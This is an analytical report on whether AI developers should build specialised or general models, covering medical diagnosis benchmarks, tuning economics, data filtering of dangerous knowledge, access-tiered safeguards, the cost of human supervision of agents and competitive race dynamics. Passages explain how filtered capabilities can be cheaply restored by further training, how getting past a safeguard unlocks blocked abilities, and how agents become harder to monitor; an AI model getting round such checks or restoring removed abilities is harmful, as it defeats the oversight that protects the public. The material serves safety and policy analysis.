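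In MAI-DxO, one language model plays five doctors. One doctor keeps a list of the three most likely diseases, another chooses tests, and a third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. A fourth watches the cost, and the fifth checks the quality of the work. In the published tests, Microsoft tried models from different companies in turn, with a single model playing all five roles in each run, although Becker's Hospital Review's *Microsoft takes step toward ‘medical superintelligence’* reported that the system brings together models from several companies.

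One patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Working alone, o3 suspected antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered poisons available in a hospital, asked the patient about hand sanitiser and confirmed the answer with a cheap test, reaching the correct diagnosis for $795.

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Estimated cost per case |
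|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3 and a spending limit | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3 and no spending limit | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels with o3 | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The doctors' score is weak evidence of how well doctors perform in ordinary practice. Microsoft recruited 21 doctors from the United States and Britain, all generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience. They worked without colleagues, textbooks, search engines, other online sources or AI. In practice, they would have sent many of these patients to a specialist. The doctors worked on the 56 most recent cases, while the AI systems did all 304. This did not put the doctors at a disadvantage, since the AI systems tended to do better on the recent cases.

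The comparison with o3 is more relevant to the choice between general and specialised systems. One panel with no spending limit cut the estimated cost by 40 per cent compared with o3 alone, but was only 3.3 percentage points more accurate, a difference that was not statistically significant. The best result came from running several panels and choosing between their answers, which took more computation than o3's single run. Weaker models gained more accuracy from the orchestrator, just as they gained more from specialisation in programming.

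A small model's low price would hardly matter in medical diagnosis. Running MAI-DxO cost about 15 cents per case, compared with thousands of dollars for medical tests, so a hospital would save more from a system that ordered one fewer scan than from one that ran on a cheaper model.

*The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) describes the system as a research demonstration that is not approved for clinical use. None of the simulated patients was healthy, so Microsoft could not measure how often the system would diagnose disease in healthy people.

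Other medical comparisons give conflicting results. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) cites an evaluation in which three general models beat two specialised clinical tools. It also cites a test in which clinical agents were slightly more accurate than ordinary language models but, in some settings, used more than ten times as much text. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), by contrast, American doctors who did not know which system had written each answer preferred OpenEvidence, a specialised tool, to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, and rated it more accurate, useful and complete.

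The source of the questions may explain part of the disagreement. The doctors who preferred OpenEvidence judged answers to questions that people had asked OpenEvidence, while general tools did better in a study that took its questions from a business version of ChatGPT. People may bring each product the kind of question it answers well. If so, each result could be correct for that product's users, and hospitals might reasonably buy both kinds of tool.

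Neither study measured what happened to patients. *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (2025) notes that there is no conclusive evidence that medical models consistently outperform general ones in everyday practice. Microsoft's project with the Mayo Clinic could provide some. In *Building a hill-climbing machine*, Suleyman (2026) predicts that their model will reach a level that general systems "simply cannot match". The Mayo Clinic will own the model, which will learn from anonymised patient records that other developers do not have. To find out whether the special training helps, somebody would have to compare the model with a leading general one that has access to the same records.

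### Protein structure

AlphaFold remains the best example of a successful specialist. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that an AI that had to fold both proteins and laundry would be worse at proteins than a system that folded only proteins, unless it developed a specialised part for them. They don't test AlphaFold against a general model, but their prediction is plausible because a language model trained mostly on text has no equivalent of AlphaFold's components for handling distances in space.

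This may also explain why specialised models did less well in the other fields. Programs, proofs, financial news and medical cases are all largely text, and general models are trained on huge amounts of text. AlphaFold, by contrast, learned from laboratory measurements, for which text about proteins is a poor substitute. If this explanation is right, specialised models should last longest in fields such as weather forecasting and materials science, where the data are mostly measurements.

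Better general models might not make AlphaFold less useful. A scientist could ask a general agent to direct the search for a drug, and the agent could run AlphaFold whenever it needed a protein structure.

### Excel and cheap open-weight models

Price matters more in office software, where people make huge numbers of fairly simple requests. Microsoft further trained MAI-Code-1-Flash, a small coding model, on spreadsheet tasks. In June 2026 Suleyman wrote that Microsoft's tuned model for Excel matched GPT-5.4 and was up to ten times as efficient. Microsoft AI's *Hill-climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel*, published in July, reported that it matched the newer GPT-5.6 on the most common tasks. The model can also run on older chips, which makes it cheaper to offer to customers. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, went further that month, in a claim that ITPro used as a headline: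 *‘We are now seeing MAI models outperform general-purpose frontier models’*.

The July result is believable, but Microsoft based it on feedback from users, who may not notice when a formula leaves out a row. A tuned model should also do best on the most common tasks, while a general model's wider knowledge would be more useful for the unusual request that an accountant makes once a year.

Microsoft had also moved only a small part of its total AI use to these in-house models. They were handling tens of thousands of requests a week in Excel and Outlook, according to Campus Technology's *Microsoft Moving to Internally Developed AI Models in Office Apps* (2026), which cites Bloomberg.

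Other companies are specialising on a larger scale, often with Chinese models. In a joint investigation published in November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that American companies use these models for their low cost, freedom to customise and performance close to the frontier, and that no American open-weight model offered the same combination.

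IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes the three companies that the committees examined. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor programming tool, on a model from Moonshot. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that had each cost at least $5,000 to run.

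The committees chose these companies as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common the practice is. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports more broadly that Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads from the leading website for open models over the previous year. Downloads are a rough measure of use, since a developer may download a model and never run it, or download it once and use it millions of times. The committees' chairmen wanted to persuade Congress that dependence on China is dangerous, but their account of why companies choose these models is credible because it rests partly on documents and briefings from the companies.

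None of the three reasons involves a preference for narrow models. Airbnb began with a broad model and customised it, and Cursor's model does the same kind of work as Claude and GPT. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one Chinese model in a larger system might take six months, but that it could replace most of the others almost immediately. Such customers could adopt cheap specialised models quickly, and drop them just as quickly if general models became cheaper or much better.

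### When a tuned model pays for itself

A simple calculation shows who gains from tuning. All the costs here are invented for illustration. Suppose a general model costs 10 cents per task. A company can spend $200,000 to make a tuned model that does the task equally well for 1 cent, a tenth of the price. Each task then saves 9 cents, so the company recovers its money after:

$200,000 ÷ $0.09 ≈ 2.2 million tasks

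How long that takes depends on how much work the company has. The last column of the table shows the company's position if it stops using the tuned model after 120 days because a much better general model has arrived.

| Tasks per day | Time to recover the $200,000 | Gain or loss after 120 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 6 years | Loss of $189,200 |
| 10,000 | About 7 months | Loss of $92,000 |
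| 80,000 | 28 days | Gain of $664,000 |

The company with 80,000 tasks a day, about as many as Airbnb's assistant handles, can replace its tuned model every few months and still make money. The smallest company probably shouldn't tune a model at all.

The company in the middle has a harder decision. A better general model might do the same task for 4 cents. The tuned model would then still save money, but only 3 cents per task, and the company would need about ten more months to recover the remaining $92,000. If it had expected this, it might have kept paying for the general model. Rapid progress in general models therefore discourages tuning even among companies that would benefit from it if prices stayed the same.

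Mistakes can matter more than prices. If the tuned model fails at one extra task in every hundred, and each failure costs $9 of an employee's time to correct, the whole saving disappears. This is a good reason to tune models for tasks where mistakes are cheap to correct or easy to detect, such as sorting messages, and to be more careful with legal advice.

A company's second specialised model could also cost much less than its first, because the company can reuse the examples it collected and the tests it wrote when it tunes the next open-weight model. The second model would benefit from the general progress that made the first one obsolete.

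### Specialised products without specialised development

Specialised products can become much more common even if developers keep building general models. Airbnb's assistant, Cursor and Microsoft's Excel model are each designed for a particular job, but all are based on broader models. Most of the evidence about customers points to growth in products like these rather than in models trained for only one field, such as AlphaFold.

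A small specialised model can depend on a large general one even if its owner never runs the large one. The NVIDIA researchers suggest training small models to imitate a large model's answers, a method called distillation. They also cite a family of small DeepSeek models that learned to reason by training on a larger DeepSeek model's answers. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese developers of using distillation to copy abilities from American models on an industrial scale. If the agencies are right, some of the cheap models that American companies now customise owe part of their quality to the frontier models they compete with.

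Customers could still change the frontier companies' strategy by spending less on their models. If enough routine work moved to cheap specialised systems, these companies would have less money for the next training run, and general development might slow. In 2026 their revenue was still growing very quickly, so this had not yet happened on a large scale.

They could respond by selling small models themselves. OpenAI already sells GPT-5.4 mini and Anthropic sells Claude Haiku, and Microsoft compares its coding model with both. They could also concentrate on work that small models do badly, such as long research projects and difficult programming. This would make their best models more capable and probably more autonomous, because the remaining tasks would be the hardest and longest.

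Cheap specialised systems could also make agents more independent. If each routine step costs a tenth as much, an agent can take many more steps for the same money, which adds to the pressure Gwern described to skip human checks. A hospital might still insist on those checks because mistakes are so serious, but a company that uses agents to sort invoices would have a strong reason to drop the checks.

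## Can a highly capable system be kept narrow and supervised?

Suleyman, Aguirre and Acemoglu all assume that developers can build a system that is excellent at some things and unable to do others. AlphaFold shows that this is possible for one kind of scientific prediction. Nobody has built a leading system for programming or legal work the same way, and the best models in those fields can also answer questions about Roman history and home cooking. Developers may have made these models broad for commercial reasons, or the breadth may be part of what makes them good at programming and law.

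### Why a narrow skill may need broad training

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) studied this in *On the creation of narrow AI*, using a puzzle simple enough to analyse. They trained small neural networks to report whether the number of 1s in certain positions of a string of 0s and 1s was odd or even. Four easy tasks each depended on their own four positions out of 64, and a fifth, harder task depended on all 16. Extra digits showed which task to do, but the networks had to learn the positions from examples.

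The hard task is difficult to learn directly because changing any one of the 16 digits reverses the answer, so a network that uses only 15 of them does no better than guessing. There are also about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions from 64, but only about 635,000 ways to choose four. A network that has learned the easy tasks can avoid most of this difficulty by combining their four answers.

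Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on all five tasks, and 27 learned the hard one within two billion examples. When they trained 40 networks on the hard task alone, none learned it within the same limit. Networks with two hidden layers also learned faster than networks with one, probably because the first layer could solve the easy tasks and the second could combine the results.

If programming works like this, a model trained only on code might never become as good as one that also learned ordinary language and logic. But Michaud and colleagues call their puzzle "fairly contrived", and they point out that self-driving cars don't need to learn from huge amounts of text. The experiment shows that broad training is sometimes necessary for a narrow skill, but not how often this happens in work that customers pay for.

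### Cutting a general model down

A developer could also train a model broadly and narrow it afterwards. This would be easy if each skill had its own group of neurons, the network's processing units. The developer could then keep the neurons for programming, for example, and delete the rest, a technique called pruning.

Michaud and colleagues found that skills are often more mixed together than this. They trained networks on two unrelated families of puzzles, then deleted the neurons that mattered least to one family. With a little more training, many of the networks recovered some of their ability at the other. But when the researchers first trained the network on the puzzles they wanted to keep, with a penalty that pushed it to use fewer neurons, they could not recover the unwanted skill afterward.

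They then tried to reduce Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, to a model that only predicted Python code. They estimated which parts of the network mattered least for Python and deleted those. After some retraining, this worked about as well as deleting parts at random, so they had not found a separate "Python" region to keep.

The main alternative to pruning is distillation, which trains a new, smaller model on a larger one's answers. Michaud and colleagues compared the two methods on a very simple task, recognising handwritten even digits with at least 97 per cent accuracy. They started with a network of 2,400 hidden neurons. Pruning generally took fewer examples than distillation to produce a network of a given size. Only pruning, and not distillation or training from scratch, could consistently produce accurate networks with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

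Pruning also did better on Python. Cutting down Llama and retraining it took much less data than distilling a new model of the same size from a larger Llama, partly because the pruned model kept much of what it had learned in Meta's original training run, while the new model started from scratch.

These results should encourage a company that wants a cheap specialized model, but they provide little evidence about safety, because Michaud and colleagues did not test what else the pruned digit and Python models could do. Distillation may be safer even where it is less efficient. A distilled model has none of its teacher's weights and is trained only on the answers its developer selects, whereas a pruned model keeps part of the general network.

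Michaud and colleagues also raise the more basic question of whether a general model is a large collection of separate skills or relies on a single general method of solving problems. If the skills are separate, developers should eventually be able to move the useful ones into a specialized model. If the model relies on a single method, a specialized model as strong as the best general ones may be very hard to build. Suleyman's forecast that narrow systems will deliver almost all of AI's benefits is much more plausible if the skills are separate.

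### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A less ambitious approach is to train a model on nearly everything except a dangerous subject. The model is still broadly capable, but it should be less useful to someone who wants to build, for example, a biological weapon.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by filtering the training data of language models with 6.9 billion parameters. They compiled a list of terms common in texts about dangerous biology and removed documents that contained several of them. The stricter of their two filters removed about 8 per cent of the documents in the main training set. The filtered models did much worse on questions related to biological threats, and no better than chance on one version of the test. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated abilities. Even a more elaborate filter, in which a second model checked the flagged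 documents, used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training.

Removing whole documents also removes the harmless material in them. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tests removing individual tokens instead, the words and parts of words that a language model processes, with medicine as a safe substitute for a dangerous subject. On medical text, the largest token-filtered model was only as good as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents was equivalent to a reduction of only about 30 times. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Compared with an unfiltered model, it was slightly worse at biology and just as good at other subjects.

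Rathi and Radford also found that filtering had a stronger effect on larger models, which is encouraging because frontier models are far larger than any they trained. They tested the common objection that a model needs to understand a dangerous subject to recognise and refuse questions about it. After training to refuse medical questions, models with the medical tokens removed from their training data refused about twice as often as unfiltered ones.

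Filtering can't stop a model from using information it receives later. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer to each question, the models could use it. An agent that can search the web may therefore find some of what its developer left out, although a person could often find the same material without an agent.

Other people can also put the knowledge back if they can download the model. O'Brien's models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject, more than ten times as much as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. But Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, calculate that this much training would cost less than $100 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues had anticipated this and argued that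 the real obstacle might be obtaining good training data. They drew their own material from biological, chemical and cybersecurity tests and data that had cost more than $200,000 to produce.

Maiwald and colleagues studied protein models, which are about as specialised as AlphaFold but could still help someone design a harmful virus. They trained models of increasing size, both with viral proteins in the training data and with them filtered out. As size increased, the filtered models improved only 36 per cent as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, compared with 99 per cent as much for other proteins. However, further training restored the lost performance on viruses, and the computing cost at most about $80 for the largest model.

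Developers may be able to make it harder to restore a filtered-out capability through further training. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out medical documents, then used some of them in one training step after every 50 ordinary ones to make the model worse at predicting medical text. To match an unfiltered model on medical text, their largest model, with about a billion parameters, needed 20 times as much further training as it would have needed after filtering alone. That further training still amounted to only about 0.01 per cent of the original training data.

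Retraining matters most for open-weight models, since a company that keeps its weights private can control who adapts them. Filtering has a more general limit, because some dangers aren't tied to a particular subject. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. A developer can remove articles about virology, but no similar set of documents teaches a model to resist being shut down.

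Some dangerous skills are also closely connected to useful ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of attacking and defending computers, and raises the question of whether dangerous abilities could emerge from harmless training data. Automated AI research would be even harder to filter out, because it relies on programming, mathematics and experimental design.

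### One model with two sets of safeguards

A company can restrict who uses an ability instead of removing it. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share the same underlying model and price. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, so anyone can use it. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos through verification programmes.

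Suppose a hospital's security team asks whether an intruder could exploit a flaw in its patient database. Fable's safeguards might block the request, while Mythos might help once the team passes Anthropic's checks, even though the model has the same knowledge of computer security in both cases.

The arrangement therefore limits what most customers can do with the model but leaves its abilities intact, so a user who gets past a safeguard can use the ability it blocked. Access restrictions also leave the model just as broad in the many fields that the safeguards don't cover.

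Safeguards can also interfere with harmless work. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the software blogger paddo (2026) reports that in Anthropic's own results for the previous versions, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. The two models had identical weights, and the gap came from cybersecurity safeguards on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. An earlier Fable model had passed some of its hardest tasks to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

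Access controls still have an important advantage over filtering, because they let defenders and medical researchers keep abilities that filtering would remove for everyone. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland and colleagues (2026) try to combine this advantage with a real difference in capability. They trained a model with separable parts for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language. A developer could remove the virology part for the public and keep it for approved scientists. In tests on models of up to five billion parameters, the results closely matched those of filtering, so the public version would lack much of the knowledge and would not depend only on safeguards to withhold it.

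### A narrow tool with human readers

If developers can't reliably remove a dangerous ability, they depend more on people to supervise its use. The best evidence that such supervision can work comes from a narrow system tested in Swedish breast screening, where two radiologists normally examine each mammogram. A trial randomly assigned half of about 106,000 women to screening in which AI estimated each woman's risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then examined most of the scans, and two examined those with the highest risk. The radiologists still decided whether to call a woman back for more tests.

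Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent for two radiologists without it, and caused no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12 per cent less common, though this difference could have been due to chance. Interim results had also shown that using AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent.

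Software that reads mammograms is close to an ideal case for supervision. It answers one well-defined question, later diagnoses show whether the answer was right, and radiologists can read a mammogram without the software. Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that human review depends on conditions like these. They write about policing, where a facial recognition system might report that a suspect probably matches a photograph. An officer doesn't have to repeat the comparison, but may know something the system doesn't, such as that the suspect was in another city that day.

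A general model may do the officer's analysis instead. If it summarises a 300-page case file, the officer has to read much of the file to check whether the summary left out an important witness, which uses up the time the summary was supposed to save. Relins and Birks add that putting a general model inside a single-purpose product doesn't solve the problem, because the model can still produce fluent but misleading text. They recommend using narrow tools where possible and pausing the operational use of general-purpose AI in policing until better evidence exists.

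The suggestion that a useful check must repeat the original work goes too far. Programmers can run tests on code they didn't write, and a computer can check a mathematical proof in much less time than it takes to find one. A police force could also have a general model sort reports into fixed categories and measure its errors against known answers, as it would with a narrow tool. The argument is strongest for summaries and recommendations, where the most serious mistake may be an omission.

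### When human judgement makes the result worse

The Swedish trial didn't test AI without radiologists, so it doesn't show how much the radiologists added. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone compared people and AI working together with each working alone, across 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together tended to reduce performance on decisions and improve it on creative work.

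Whether people and AI did better together depended largely on which was better alone. In identifying fake hotel reviews, AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, AI alone 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. People who know a subject well can tell when to overrule the software, but those who know less may overrule it when it is right.

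These experiments date from 2020 to 2023, before today's agents. Models have since overtaken people at many more tasks, so more decisions may now resemble the hotel reviews. But a supervisor who lowers average accuracy by introducing a few small errors could still be worth having if they prevent one disaster, and ordinary accuracy experiments rarely measure that.

A more recent study got good results by having AI check people's work. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Korom and colleagues tested a tool built on OpenAI's general model GPT-4o during 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi. The tool reviewed clinicians' notes and alerted them to possible mistakes, but the clinicians made the decisions. Those with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI, which had an interest in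 the outcome, helped run the study. The result still suggests that a general model can work well with people if its role is narrow and they understand the work.

People may lose that understanding as they use AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths that can become cancer. Before that, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 per cent of examinations. Afterwards, the rate in examinations without AI fell to 22.4 per cent. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes might explain part of the fall. But if doctors lose skill by relying on AI, they also become worse at noticing its mistakes.

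### The cost of approving every step

Screening involves one decision at a time, but an agent may take hundreds of actions to complete a task. People can approve each action before it happens, watch the agent and stop it if something goes wrong, or review the finished result.

Suppose an agent takes *a* seconds over each action, a person takes *h* seconds to check one, and the agent has to wait for approval of a share *p* of its actions. Its hourly output is:

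actions per hour = 3,600 ÷ (*a* + *p* × *h*)

The table assumes each check takes 30 seconds. The figures are invented, but they show what happens when a company replaces an agent with one ten times as fast.

| Arrangement | Slower agent (10 seconds per action) | Faster agent (1 second per action) |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves every action | 90 actions an hour | 116 actions an hour |
| A person approves one action in 20 | 313 | 1,440 |
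| A person reviews only the result | 360 | 3,600 |

If a person takes 30 seconds to approve every action, the delay Gwern described limits any agent to 120 actions an hour, and the faster agent produces only 29 per cent more than the slower one. Running several agents at once wouldn't raise the limit unless the company also employed more people to check them. Cutting each check to three seconds would raise the faster agent's output to 900 actions an hour, but three seconds may only be enough time to click a button.

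Monitoring avoids most of the delay but allows some mistakes to happen. If the faster agent starts doing something harmful and its supervisor takes a minute to notice, the agent will have taken about 60 more actions. This may not matter if the agent is editing a draft, since the supervisor can restore an earlier version. It matters much more if the agent is making payments or deleting records.

Reviewing the result takes the least effort, and works well if any mistakes show up in the result. A programmer can test finished code, for example. But an agent could write an accurate report after sending a confidential file to the wrong company, and nothing in the report would show it. A sensible company might therefore require approval for actions it can't reverse and monitor the rest. This gives people time to examine a few important decisions properly, provided the company has identified the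 right ones.

### What users do in practice

Anthropic studied how people supervise its coding agent, Claude Code, in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). New users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with about 5 per cent for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between one user message and the next. Anthropic attributes the difference to users moving from approving individual actions to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, because users who approve each action can reject a bad one before it happens and have less need to interrupt.

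But the figures don't measure how well people supervised. Experienced users let more than 90 per cent of turns continue without interruption, and they may have checked the work or been doing something else. The agent provided part of the oversight by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. These questions help only when the agent recognises that it is uncertain, so they are poor protection against mistakes it makes confidently.

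The longest turns, about one in a thousand, also grew from less than 25 minutes to more than 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Watching an agent continuously for that long takes up much of the time the agent saves, and a person who looks away has to reconstruct what happened. The company can use another AI system to watch the agent instead, but then people have to judge whether that system is reliable.

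In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*). This affects the fastest agents most, because their users have the strongest reason to monitor them instead of approving their actions. A legal duty to keep a person in charge wouldn't solve the problem if that person couldn't tell what the agent was doing.

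## What a company gives up by holding back

Human checks slow an agent down, and a model without certain abilities is useful to fewer customers. A company might accept both drawbacks to make its AI safer. But its rivals may take the customers it loses and build the dangerous system anyway, so the company has to consider how much safety it would gain by giving up that revenue.

### A market with two companies

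The numbers in this example are illustrative. Two AI companies share a market worth 100, and each chooses whether to build general models or hold back and sell more limited ones. If they choose the same strategy, they split the market evenly. If only one builds general models, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. Each company that builds them also imposes an expected loss of 10 on each company, including itself, because an accident would bring lawsuits, bans and nervous customers to the whole industry.

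| One company's result | Its rival holds back | Its rival builds general models |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 50 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| It builds general models | 80 − 10 = 70 | 50 − 20 = 30 |

If its rival holds back, a company gets 70 by building general models and 50 by holding back. If its rival builds them, it gets 30 by building and 10 by holding back. Building is worth 20 more either way, so both companies build and end up with 30 each, although they could have had 50 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

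If *s* is the lone developer's share of the market and *d* is the expected loss that each developer imposes, then:

gain from building = *s* − 50 − *d*

A company's gain from building general models is the same whether its rival builds them or holds back. With a share of 80 and a loss of 10, the gain is 20. If the share falls below 60 and the loss stays the same, the gain becomes negative and each company does better by holding back. For example, a company that builds alone and takes 55 per cent of the market ends up with 45, less than the 50 it would have had by holding back. At a share of 80, a penalty above 20 for building general models also makes holding back the better choice. With a penalty of 25, a company that builds gets 45 instead of 50 if its rival holds back, and 5 instead of 10 if its rival builds.

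If Suleyman is right that focused systems can deliver almost all of AI's benefits, customers would have little reason to leave a company that held back, and the lone developer's share might be below 60. Microsoft could then hold back before its competitors and lose little.

### What the example leaves out

The real industry has more than two companies. If there were ten, a company that built general models would bear only a tenth of the harm it did to the industry, instead of half. A company that held back would also remove only one of ten sources of danger.

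Companies also make this choice repeatedly, which can help them hold back. Suppose the two companies choose again every year, and each holds back only as long as the other does. A company that broke this arrangement would gain 20 in the first year and lose 20 in every later year, because the other company would then build too. Holding back is therefore better unless the company cares less than half as much about each year as about the one before. But the arrangement fails if a company can hide what it is building, or if one year's head start lets it automate its research and stay ahead for good.

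Reputation could reduce the lone developer's share. A bank may pay more for a supplier it trusts, especially after an accident at another company.

Finally, the companies may disagree about the danger. At a share of 80, a company is better off holding back if it expects its own models to do it more than 30 in harm. If one company expects 5 and the other expects 40, the first builds and the second holds back, so the less worried company has most of the market.

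### Racing to the precipice

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied a harsher contest in *Racing to the Precipice*, which Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute first published in 2013. In their model, several teams try to build the first very powerful AI, and the winner takes everything. Each team has a fixed level of capability and chooses how much care to take, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus care wins. The probability of disaster is 1 minus the winner's care.

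The teams' choices also depend on what Armstrong and his colleagues call enmity, or how much a team minds losing to a rival that builds the AI safely. At the highest level, a team thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. They found that more enmity, more teams and, more surprisingly, more information can each increase the danger.

A simple case of their model shows why. Suppose two teams have the highest level of enmity, and their capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1. If neither team knows how capable either of them is, each does best by choosing a care level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent.

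If both teams know both capabilities, the stronger team's level of care can be no greater than its lead. With capabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, the limit is 0.1, because if the stronger team took any more care, the weaker team could win by abandoning nearly all of its own. The risk is then 90 per cent. A team with a large lead can be much safer, but the average lead is only one third, so the average risk is 67 per cent.

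AI companies know a good deal about each other's capabilities, because they release AI systems that anyone can test. In this model, that knowledge is most dangerous when the race is close. Suleyman suggests that companies disclose their capabilities to responsible third parties, which would avoid the problem if those parties kept the details from rivals. The result applies only to information about capability. Evidence that a rival was being careful could make it easier for a company to be careful too.

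### Anthropic's sales and commitments

Anthropic's accounts give some idea of what it would lose by holding back, though no company's accounts show the numbers in the example. Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026 in a registration statement, or S-1, which American companies file before they sell shares to the public. It added third-quarter figures a week later.

Anthropic's revenue from July to September was $17.0 billion, about 12 times as much as a year earlier. The company still made an operating loss of $567 million, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). It blamed the loss mainly on $5 billion of computing rented at short notice and a $2 billion charge for matching donations.

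*Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year came from customers who pay by usage. This gives Anthropic a direct interest in autonomy, since an agent that works through the night uses more computing than one that waits until morning for approval. Anthropic told investors that it wants Claude to handle assignments lasting weeks, with millions of copies working at once. It also warned that human reviewers may be unable to keep up.

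OpenAI has published much less about its finances. In January 2026 its finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote that annualised revenue had grown from $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025, and that its computing capacity had grown at a similar rate. She described a cycle in which more computing capacity brings in more revenue, which then pays for more capacity. By that account, a company that held back would interrupt the cycle.

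Anthropic has already promised to pay for much of its future growth. Rijo puts its purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. One equipment lease costs $125.2 billion over five years, or about $25 billion a year, which is more than a third of that revenue. Franzen notes that many customers have made no long-term commitment, and that Anthropic may have to pay for capacity it doesn't use. If it failed to meet some of these obligations, it could default on others.

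Because of these commitments, a company can much more easily afford to slow down than to give up general models. At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Its operating expenses for the quarter were $17.5 billion, so it could have covered about two years of expenses at that rate without any revenue. If it delayed its next model by six months, it could also still sell its current models. But if it limited itself permanently to medicine and law, it would have to pay for computing that it had ordered for general models.

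In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as a plan to build AI that improves itself. He says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. If Anthropic is right, it could lose far more from a long delay than the sales it missed in the meantime.

### How long a lead lasts

In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, largely because Anthropic had focused early on business customers. Axios warned that the lead "could be fleeting", particularly because Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion.

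Anthropic did struggle that summer. Mowshowitz writes that people disliked several of its models while OpenAI's Astra impressed them, though he mentions claims that AI use is usually lower in the third quarter. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from about 144 per cent to 47 per cent. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Nolan suggests this may reflect competition.

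So an AI company can lose a lead within a few months without necessarily losing its customers, since growth of 47 per cent in three months is still very fast. The amended filing also reports "net revenue retention" of about 900 per cent, meaning existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier.

A company may therefore lose much less by falling slightly behind than the difference between 50 and 20 in the example. This makes Microsoft's choice to stay a few months behind the frontier easier to understand. But Anthropic was still selling general models when its growth slowed, so its experience is weak evidence of what would happen to a company that stopped selling them. Short leads also make being first less valuable, unless automated research lets the leader pull further ahead.

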